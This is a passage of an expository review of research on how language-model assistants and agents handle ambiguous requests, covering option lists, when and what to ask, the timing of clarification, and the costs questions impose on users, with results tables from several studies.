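Unlike a travel site, which already has a list of flights, a language model has to generate the possible meanings of a request and an answer for each. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a model to respond with up to five answers, each labelled with its interpretation of the request. For the request about horror films and thrillers, the model writes one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. Users can find the right query from the labels without reading the code.

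The training needs only a list of valid answers for each question. It uses different rewards for ambiguous and clear questions:

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{\text{valid answers found}}{\text{all valid answers}} \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{\text{valid answers found}}{\text{all answers given}}$$

The first measure is called recall and the second precision. If a question has two valid answers and the model lists both along with a wrong one, its reward is still 1. If a question has one valid answer and the model lists it with two others, the reward falls to one third. For conversations, where answers can differ in wording, the reward gives partial credit for overlapping words.

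Recall equals the expected utility of the user's pick in the special case where all valid readings are equally likely and an answer is either right or useless. Recall therefore doesn't reward the model for putting the most likely reading first or for leaving out one that hardly anyone would mean.

Saparina and Lapata trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on database requests and on questions about passages of text, asked in the middle of a conversation. They compared it with prompted models and with a model trained to imitate example answers.

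| Method | Text: all valid answers found, ambiguous questions | Text: precision, clear questions | Databases: all valid answers found, ambiguous requests | Databases: precision, clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, 4 billion parameters | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Prompting, 235 billion parameters | 45.5% | 42.1% | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| Imitation, 4 billion parameters | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
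| Trained with the two rewards | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

Training with the two rewards produced the most complete lists in both tasks. On a separate collection of database requests not used in training, the model trained this way found every valid answer 49% of the time, compared with 38% for the large prompted model and 9% for the imitation model.

The result for clear questions about text is less attractive. Precision was 41%, so people who asked a question with one meaning often also got answers to questions they hadn't asked. The training mix may be partly responsible, since it contained three ambiguous examples for every clear one, while clear questions were far more common in the original data. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are better than a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake. Their argument is reasonable for a request that could delete records, but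 most questions about a passage of text carry no such risk.

They also compared the lists with ACT, a method that trains a model to ask clarifying questions. The lists scored 83.0 and ACT 75.1 on a measure of how close the answers were in meaning to the correct ones. This is only weak evidence that listing is better than asking, because ACT used an older base model. The researchers also tried clarifying questions instead of lists in their own system, and report that the questions did no better.

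An option set is useful only if its labels are accurate. Three annotators checked 172 pairs of interpretations and answers, and judged that the interpretation matched the answer in 90% of cases for text and 92% for databases. The failures included labels such as "The question is ambiguous", which don't help the user choose, and database queries that didn't do what their labels described. A wrong label is a serious fault because a user who can't read the code has to rely on it.

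### How many options to list

The limit of five readings covers most ambiguous questions in existing datasets, and Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may be better when there are more. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) build a finer rule into a system that answers questions from retrieved documents.

| Plausible options | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or three | List each option with a brief answer, then ask which one the user means |
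| Four to eight | List the options without answers and ask |
| Many, or no clear limit | Ask an open question |

For example, a user asks whether "the language" that descended from Common Brittonic is still spoken. The documents mention Welsh, Breton and Cornish, so the system says a little about each and asks which one the user had in mind. The user may not need to reply, because the answer is already there, whereas they would have to reply to a list of eight names.

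The researchers trained small models on 3,509 conversations, including many requests that look ambiguous but aren't, such as a question about "this division" from someone who has already said which division they work in. The best model, with 3 billion parameters, correctly decided whether to clarify in 96.6% of test cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model that received only instructions, was correct in 73.1%. It recognised 93% of the ambiguous requests but treated about half of those that only looked ambiguous as if they were.

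GPT-5.6 Sol's lists were also incomplete. When documents were available, nearly all the options it named were correct, but it named only 64% of those it should have, compared with 91% for the small model. A user whose meaning is missing from the list is worse off than the theory of option sets suggests, since they may pick a similar option after concluding that the system can't help. The small model had the advantage of training on data built the same way as the test, though a similar model kept its lead in banking and telecommunications, which the training hadn't covered.

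These cut-offs are a designer's judgement. *AQUA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people would set them in similar places. Jang and Kim collected questions about photographs and assigned each a suitable response. For 50 questions of each type, they also had three annotators per question choose between answering, listing the possibilities and asking for clarification.

| Question and photograph | Assigned response | GPT-5 gave it | Small trained model gave it | Annotators' majority agreed |
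|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What food is on the baking tray?", with one tray | Answer | 90% | 100% | 50 of 50 |
| "What toppings are on this?", with one obvious hot dog | Infer what "this" means and answer | 1% | 77% | 48 of 50 |
| "What is this player doing right now?", with two players | List both | 0.3% | 82% | 32 of 50 |
| "What shape is this furniture?", in a crowded room | Ask | 1% | 86% | 32 of 50 |

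GPT-5, now an old model, almost never listed the possibilities or asked for clarification without instructions. Even when a prompt described the possible responses, GPT-5 listed the possibilities in only 11% of the cases that called for it. Its score on the hot-dog questions probably understates its performance, because a plain answer about the toppings seems to count as the wrong response if it doesn't explain what "this" refers to, and the annotators had no separate option for such an answer.

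The trained model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. Its scores on the last two rows measure how often it matched the assigned response, but people agreed with that response only 64% of the time, so a model that scored 100% would be following a convention that many people don't share. Some of the disagreement came from photographs with three or four possible objects, where some annotators would list them and others would ask. In other cases, they disagreed about whether one object stood out enough to answer about it directly.

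The annotators were also choosing how to reply, not reading the replies as users would. Saparina and Lapata describe long answers that cover several readings as "potentially overwhelming for users", but they didn't test this on users. De Toni and colleagues keep their sets small because people can properly compare only a few alternatives at once, citing Simon (1955) and March (1978). None of these studies timed people reading a list or checked how often they found the answer they wanted. Until someone does, a limit of two or three full answers seems sensible for a chatbot, mainly because a longer list quickly takes more effort to read than a short question.

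### Options in text and in action

Option sets suit text because one reply can contain several answers. If a reply explains both the 1967 and the 2016 film of *The Jungle Book*, the reader loses only a few seconds skipping the one they don't need. Booking two flights for the same morning is more wasteful. An assistant could buy both tickets and let the traveller cancel one, but if cancelling lowers the trip's value by 3 or more, this is no better than booking C.

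For most actions, then, an option set is only a proposal until the user picks. Waiting for that choice is a drawback when the user is asleep or the fares are about to rise. Suppose the traveller replies in time with probability s and otherwise misses the trip, an outcome worth 0. Showing A and B is then worth 10s, so booking C at once is better if s is below 0.7.

The assistant can often combine the two kinds of hedge. It can show A and B and add that it will book C at six o'clock if it hears nothing. If C is still available at the same price by then, this is worth

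$$10s + 7(1-s) = 7 + 3s$$

before subtracting the effort of reading the message. A traveller who replies gets the best flight, and one who doesn't gets the compromise.

Software agents can use option sets for larger jobs if they separate preparing an action from carrying it out. Saparina and Lapata suggest that an agent could follow several interpretations in parallel. It could write two versions of a database update, test each on a copy of the database and show the user what each would change. This uses more computing time but leaves the real records unchanged until the user chooses. An agent can also draft two versions of an email, but once it sends one, the user can no longer choose the other.

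## Asking: which question, and when

An assistant can't offer the user a choice after it has sent an email or paid for a ticket, so if it has no good compromise, it has to ask first. It can use the value-of-information rule to compare questions, but it still has to think of them.

A question is useful only if different answers would lead to different actions, the user can answer it, and the assistant can't find the answer by looking.

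| Question to the traveller | Could the answer change the booking? | Can the traveller answer? | Can the assistant look it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a lower price matter more than avoiding a stop? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would you like a window or an aisle seat? | No, because every flight has both | Yes | No |
| How long is the stop on flight A? | Yes | Probably not | Yes, in the timetable |
| How many euros is an hour of your time worth? | Yes | Hardly anyone can | No |

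Only the first question is worth sending as it stands. The assistant could replace the last one with a choice between two real flights.

*ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, includes a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether the user wanted the list sorted, and if so in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and how to handle the ID, and didn't ask about the sorting order until its third turn. CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ascending ID without asking anything. The benchmark counts this as a failure, which seems harsh for a guess that the user could reverse in seconds.

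### Reducing uncertainty or changing the plan

A common method is to ask the question that most reduces uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains agents that search databases, modify orders and book services, rewarding questions that narrow down the user's goal and make later actions more reliable. But as with the seat, some of what an assistant is unsure about doesn't affect the decision.

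In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can tell which missing facts matter. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts about the day that are missing from the records.

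The agent can question the operator, run optimisation software and submit a plan. It is told that only its first plan counts, although it can revise a rejected plan up to twice. The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

Because each task is an optimisation problem, the researchers can calculate how much each missing fact matters. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of not knowing a fact h is

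$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}$$

where ℓ is the loss of plan x, θ is the problem without the fact and θ_h is the problem with it. This is the minimax regret from the section on hedging, used here to value a question. In the flight example, C is the safest booking and falls 3 short of a flight worth 10 under either hypothesis, so the regret of not knowing the traveller's priority is 0.3.

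In one task, an agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The records say vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today it has to return by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same with or without that limit. The second fact is called a twin: a fact of the same kind as a relevant one that leaves the best plan unchanged. An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts equally often.

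A fact can lower the best possible outcome and still not be worth asking about, because it doesn't change the best choice. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, so the agent needs to know it.

The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.141 if it knows all the other facts. Similarly, in the earlier example of the traveller's colleague, neither of two questions was useful without the other.

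Tang and colleagues tested four recent models with a simulated operator. They also checked how well each model could plan when it had all the facts at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan, all facts given | Loss of first plan, facts available by asking | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 39% | 32% |
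| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% |

Most of the loss came from missing information, because all four models planned far better when they had every fact. When they had to ask, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks. The three models that asked regularly were only slightly more likely to learn a relevant fact than a twin, and on 17 larger tasks this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on these larger tasks and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

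An agent could do better by drafting a plan before asking questions. If the draft brings vehicle 1 back at 11:30 and vehicle 2 at 10:15, an earlier deadline for vehicle 1 is more likely to force a change to the plan, so the agent should ask about that vehicle first. Tang and colleagues suggest using the optimisation software to rank questions by regret, but they haven't tested this.

The ban on general questions makes the task harder than some real conversations, in which a dispatcher who is asked "Has anything changed today?" might well mention the early return. But when 19 participants played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers therefore adjusted their simulation to behave more like the participants.

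Rejections still helped the agents recover, and their average losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.62 after up to two revisions. GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62 despite asking almost nothing, so a good final plan is weak evidence that an agent asked good questions.

### Preferences in vague terms

The missing facts in Ask2Decide are precise, but people often describe what they want more loosely. A "comfortable" flight could mean more legroom, fewer stops or a later departure, and the traveller may not have decided which. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) call such descriptions soft, and define softness as the extent to which a description allows several valid interpretations.

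They first checked this definition with 62 people, using 50 descriptions of school essays. Some participants wrote down how they would interpret a description, and others rated how soft it was. Descriptions with more distinct interpretations were rated softer (correlation 0.73). The two researchers who grouped the interpretations often disagreed about which ones belonged together, but they mostly agreed on roughly how many distinct interpretations there were.

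Further information didn't always make a description clearer. In conversations designed to narrow the description down, its softness fell by an average of 1.94 points on a five-point scale. In conversations where the user later contradicted an earlier statement, softness fell from 3.02 to 2.00 and then rose to 3.53.

Holter and colleagues built AttriFy, a system that uses an estimate of softness to decide when to ask. A language model writes ten ways of measuring the quality the user described, and the system scores from 0 to 100 how much the ten differ in meaning.

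| Softness score | What AttriFy does |
|---|---|
| 65 or more | Asks a clarifying question |
| Between 30 and 65 | Proposes a measure, then asks a clarifying question |
| 30 or less | Proposes a measure, then invites the user to suggest something else |

In the middle range, the proposed measure works like a draft.

In a second study, 32 people used AttriFy and a simpler chatbot that proposed measures at every step. The two systems did not differ significantly in how well participants felt they could express what they meant, or in how much effort it took. Twelve participants preferred AttriFy, 16 the simpler chatbot, and four had no preference. Most of those with a preference chose whichever system they had used second, so these figures aren't clear evidence for either one.

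Some participants found that the questions helped them work out what they valued. One said that being asked whether they looked only for clarity made them think of other qualities. Another complained that AttriFy kept asking whether they preferred ambiguity or a tidy ending, which didn't interest them at all.

During these conversations, the softness score rose after 85 answers and fell after 89. It rose from 39 to 62 after one participant explained that strong reasoning required empirical evidence, peer-reviewed sources and a way of tying the findings together. This rise looks partly like a flaw in the measure, because each added requirement can be interpreted in several ways even as the overall aim becomes clearer.

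The score also doesn't show whether the different interpretations matter. If a teacher only wants to choose a winner, the system could rank the essays under each interpretation and ask only when the interpretations produce different winners.

A user's reply may also fail to settle anything. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who give vague, wrong, contradictory or off-topic answers, as well as users who answer precisely or refuse to answer. In principle, a system should keep asking until it has every necessary detail and no two details conflict, or until the user refuses to say more, and then answer. The ten models tested tended to answer too early, and their decisions got worse as the conversations grew longer.

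### Finding out what is missing

An agent repairing software often starts with an incomplete bug report and thousands of files that may contain the missing details. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this with 500 real bug reports and feature requests. They had GPT-4o shorten each one, removing details such as error messages and pieces of code. Another copy of GPT-4o, which could see the full report, played the user and said so when the report didn't contain an answer.

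When the prompt required them to ask questions, all six models solved more of the shortened tasks, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps when it could ask, an average of 75 compared with 65 when it couldn't.

Recognising when to ask was harder. In a separate test, models received a full or shortened report and could choose whether to ask. One prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, and another said asking was critical to success.

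| Model | Needed questions missed, told it may ask | Unneeded questions, told it may ask | Needed questions missed, told asking is critical | Unneeded questions, told asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
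| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Missed questions are given as a percentage of the shortened reports, and unneeded questions as a percentage of the full reports. Stronger encouragement to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 more selective, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything. Deepseek-v2 asked less often, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either prompt. These models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that one instruction will affect every model the same way.

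The test was also fairly easy, because the shortened reports were obviously less detailed than the originals. The researchers found that naturally incomplete reports tended to include more code, error messages and instructions for reproducing the problem than the shortened ones did. A gap in a report that otherwise looks complete may be harder to notice.

The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code before asking what behaviour the user wanted. It learned nearly as much from about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. Deepseek-v2 often asked for technical details that a typical user wouldn't know.

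Some models asked the user which files to change, though they could have found this out themselves. Llama and Deepseek-v2 got this information from the user in about 30% of tasks. Qwen 3 Coder got it in 19%, but often searched the code for it again afterward. It solved 52% of the tasks where the user had told it which files to change and 55% of the others.

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tests a multi-agent system that separates finding missing information from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of a set of underspecified software tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked fewer questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The system may have done better because an agent whose only job is to find missing information is less likely to guess at it than one that is also writing code.

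*CONTRA* (2026) reports that the *Ask or Assume?* method, which uses a separate gap-finder, often omits necessary questions, as does simply prompting a model to ask. CONTRA first searches broadly for possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. When each method could ask up to five questions, CONTRA had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones, with agents based on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

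### How long a question can wait

An agent that explores first can ask better questions, but it may build on a wrong guess before it asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

The paper describes this loss with a simple bound:

$$VOI(t) \le VOI(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

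Here VOI(t) is the value of the missing information at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on it. If 40% of the actions depend on it, the answer is worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start. The bound assumes the agent can't undo those actions, which is more realistic for sent emails than for code.

To measure the effect of timing, the researchers removed information from tasks and supplied it later. They used 84 task variants, four models and more than 6,000 runs. The information concerned the goal, the inputs (such as which data to use), a constraint or the background. In some runs the agent had everything from the start, and in others it never received the missing part. In the rest, a user message supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the task normally took. The agents couldn't ask questions, so their ability to notice a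 gap didn't affect the results.

The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short jobs with software tools), SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) and TheAgentCompany (simulated office work). The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
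| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Inputs, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Inputs, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task nearly doubled the success rate, while learning it 70% of the way through didn't help. These tasks usually took 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% point came after the first or second step. An agent that waits until its fourth step to check the goal may already have missed most of the benefit.

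According to the paper, information about inputs remained useful until about halfway. On MCP-Atlas, however, the advantage at 30% and 50% was only 0.03, or about one extra success among the 28 combinations of task and model. The result for goals is more convincing, with 14 successes out of 18 at 10% and 7 at 70%, but it also comes from a small sample.

The paper's summary makes a stronger claim, that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since information about the goal raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 even at 90%. The difference might be because code is relatively easy to rewrite. Some of these tasks also normally took a single step, so all five messages arrived at the same time. And the agents did better when they received information about inputs at 10% than when they had it from the start, which suggests that chance considerably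 affected the figures.

The other results are less informative. On TheAgentCompany, success never exceeded 29% even with complete information, so timing could make little difference. On MCP-Atlas, at least one of three attempts succeeded in only 12% of cases, whether or not constraints were missing. Too few tasks had missing background to draw a conclusion.

Delay could also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier steps that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0% to 22% between the first and last messages. The researchers treat this as an upper limit on wasted work, since some of those steps may have given the agent useful information.

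The safest lesson is that an agent should ask about the user's goal before doing much work, especially work that is hard to undo. It can wait to ask about inputs, because it may find the answers itself. A travel assistant should ask whether the traveller is going to Portland, Oregon or Portland, Maine before comparing fares, but it can check the traveller's calendar before asking about departure times.

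### When agents ask without being told

The study also included 300 sessions in which agents could choose when to ask, using incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, and the first came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, with the first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. None of the models usually asked early enough to benefit fully from information about the goal.

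*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" for asking in half of the tasks, but every task was missing information, so that isn't obviously too often. Agents completed only 3% of sessions with GPT-5.2 and 11% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper suggests that the quality of questions may matter more than their frequency, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that.

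Some newer models do ask when the instructions emphasise it. In Ask2Decide, where the agent was told that its first plan would count and that it should ask beforehand, Gemini 3.8 Flash asked about four questions per task and GPT-6.1 Sol about eight, but GLM-5.3 Flash still asked almost none. These results aren't directly comparable with the 300 sessions, because the tasks and instructions were different, and they don't show whether the newer models would ask at the right time without a reminder.

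Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
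|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
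| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code stopped to offer a choice of approaches nearly three times as often as it stopped to clarify a vague request. Many of its other stops had little to do with preferences, such as those to get a password, which the user has to supply however clear the request is. Of users' interruptions, 32% supplied context or corrections. A good question might have prevented some of these, but no early question could have prevented the 5% in which people changed the requirements.

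New users interrupted about 5% of Claude Code's turns, and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They seem to rely more on watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

These figures don't show whether Claude Code asked the right questions. Anthropic used Claude to classify its reasons for asking, and cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may also have affected how often it asked.

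### How people ask while working together

People often act on an unclear instruction and then check the result. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a building game based on Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't place blocks. The other, the builder, placed them by following the architect's instructions.

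The conversations included 40 places where a word such as "that" could refer to more than one thing. A clarifying question came soon after only one of them. Many of the ambiguities were harmless, as when the architect said "that's perfect" and the builder only needed to know that the work was finished. In other cases, the builder guessed what the architect meant.

Builders' questions were mostly about the task. Some asked whether they were repeating a pattern or working on both sides. Others placed a few blocks and asked "like that?", which gave the architect something concrete to correct. Language models given the same conversations asked more about unclear references and less about the task than the builders did. They also didn't act first and then check, as some builders had.

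Guessing sometimes caused extra work. In one conversation, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead without asking and later had to redo much of the structure. At the same point, a model asked whether it should mirror the blocks across a particular plane. That question might have prevented the mistake.

Acting first makes sense when corrections are easy, as with bookings that the traveller can cancel. In a building game, placing one block and asking "like that?" can be easier for both players than discussing coordinates. Before repeating a large structure on the other side, though, it is probably better to ask.

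## What questions cost the people who answer them

Answering a question costs a person something, even when the question prevents a mistake. The rule for choosing between the three responses subtracts this cost as a single number, c, which the flight examples usually set at 1. In practice, c has several parts. People spend time and effort on a question, and may have to interrupt other work. They sometimes give a wrong answer or find the question annoying. Answering can also make them check the result less carefully, which is easy to overlook because the people affected tend to be satisfied.

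### Less careful checking

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or planning a night in New York. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half received one after answering two questions.

Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one scenario, participants needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the chatbot might ask whether they would rather install it themselves or pay someone else. The chatbot asked about two of the three parts. The researchers planted an error in two of each participant's three recommendations. Each error broke a requirement without ignoring the participant's answers. Someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might read that they could, but that the mounting bracket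 would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error by comparing the recommendation with them. They then accepted the recommendation unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted to change and wrote a request.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
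| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Recommendations with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "Understood what mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences are statistically significant, though several only narrowly. Some of the extra acceptance is welcome, because the recommendations suited people better after the questions. Participants asked for changes because of personal taste in 11% of cases, down from 19%. But a better fit doesn't justify accepting a faulty recommendation, such as a lock that arrives too late. Acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct and faulty recommendations, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept whatever they received.

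The extra errors that people let through were mostly on the points the chatbot had asked about.

| Paragraph with the error | Left unchanged | Participant named the error |
|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 57% | 38% |
| Questions asked, but about other parts | 59% | 37% |
| Question asked about this part | 72% | 23% |

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. One comes from research on grounding, the way people in conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. After discussing how to fit the lock and seeing their answer in the recommendation, people may treat the whole topic as settled, including the deadline. The other is that personalisation may lead people to skim text that obviously suits them. Paragraphs on the points the chatbot asked about followed the participant's own choice, while the remaining paragraph followed a random one.

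A third possible explanation is familiarity. Participants had already thought about some of the options, so they could read about them faster. Zheng and colleagues doubt that this is enough to explain why people also felt less need to double-check. General trust in the chatbot didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a simple increase in trust is also an unlikely explanation.

The experiment can't separate grounding from personalisation, because every answer also shaped the recommendation. If personalisation is responsible, an assistant that correctly inferred a traveller's taste from past bookings would cause the same drop in checking without asking anything, so the drop wouldn't be a reason to guess rather than ask. Researchers could test this by giving some participants recommendations that match their tastes without asking about them first.

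It is also unclear whether people overlooked the errors or noticed them and chose not to fix them. When the researchers later pointed out each error, participants who had answered questions said they had noticed 40% of the errors, compared with 50% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Even when people said they had noticed an error, they had left the paragraph unchanged 24% of the time.

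Nobody had to live with the lock or the apartment, and people may check more carefully when the choice affects them. But these errors were relatively easy to find. In a pilot study with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, and only one spotted a factual error that couldn't be found without opening a source.

The remedies Zheng and colleagues suggest include extra checks by the system on the topics it has asked about, and a note telling the user which requirements it has checked. If the traveller says price matters more than stops, the assistant should make sure the cheap flight still arrives before their meeting, because the traveller may now be less likely to check.

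### Time and effort

Only 17% of participants in that experiment agreed that answering the questions took extra effort, but they answered just two questions per decision, each with two ready-made options. Zheng and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which clarifying questions increased trust and confidence but could require more mental effort.

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, studied much longer series of questions. Each participant had to find an Amazon product. They read its description, which then disappeared, and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether particular features were relevant to the product. After each answer they saw the system's 16 top-ranked products, and they could stop at any time. The system replaced every answer with the correct one from the product description in one version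 of the study (53 people) and used the participants' own answers in the other (48 people).

| Measure | Answers corrected | Answers used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Time per answer, average | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Wrong answers | 17% | 12% |
| "Not sure" | 10% | 10% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
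| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

A single question took only a few seconds, so most of the burden came from the number of questions. Participants spent roughly 80 seconds per product on questions in the first version and 130 in the second, probably because wrong answers misdirected the system, which made its next questions less relevant and the search longer. Participants were also paid to find a particular product, so someone shopping for themselves might give up sooner.

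Answering a question takes time but can also save time later, and a good test has to count both. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with this in mind. The researchers simulated the next few turns of conversation after each possible reply and scored the result on quality, length and how engaging it was. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to prefer the replies that led to higher scores.

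In a test of CollabLLM, 201 people recruited online each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants. These were CollabLLM, the same Llama model without the extra training, and that second model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. Participants had at least eight exchanges with their assistant and didn't know which one it was.

People working with CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those with the plain model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one, which implies that the prompt made people about 6% slower. One person complained that the prompted model asked "the same questions over and over". Asking more questions therefore doesn't save time by itself. CollabLLM must have learned something the prompt didn't provide, such as which questions to ask and when to stop.

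The comparison still doesn't prove that better questions saved the time. The training also favoured shorter conversations, so people may have had less to read. But saving time doesn't seem to have made the documents worse. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document as very good, compared with 39% for the plain model, and average satisfaction was 17.6% higher. CollabLLM had the prompted model's fault too, since one participant said they were asked for information they had already given.

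### Wrong and invented answers

The rule for asking can account for wrong answers if the error rate is known. In the first version of the product search, 19% of the answers other than "not sure" were wrong. If the traveller answered the question about price and stops wrongly that often, the question's value would fall from 3 to about 1.5. If a quarter of the answers were wrong, its value would be 1, no more than the assumed cost of asking.

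These error rates don't transfer directly to a traveller. The participants had to remember the description of a product that somebody else had picked, which is probably harder than stating their own wishes. But the researchers also removed people who seemed to answer at random, which an assistant can't do with its users.

Response time helps little in spotting mistakes. Wrong answers took 7.1 seconds on average and correct ones 6.6, while people who chose "not sure" took 10.8. The wording of the question was a better guide, since almost all the answers to a small set of questions were wrong. A system that records which answers users later contradict could find such questions and drop them.

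The layout can influence answers too. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, analysed 74.6 million cases in which Bing showed a clarifying question above its search results, with two to five clickable answers. Some users saw the same answers in a different order. When there were two answers, the same answer got a higher share of clicks on the left than on the right in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean position had no effect. Longer answers also tended to get more clicks.

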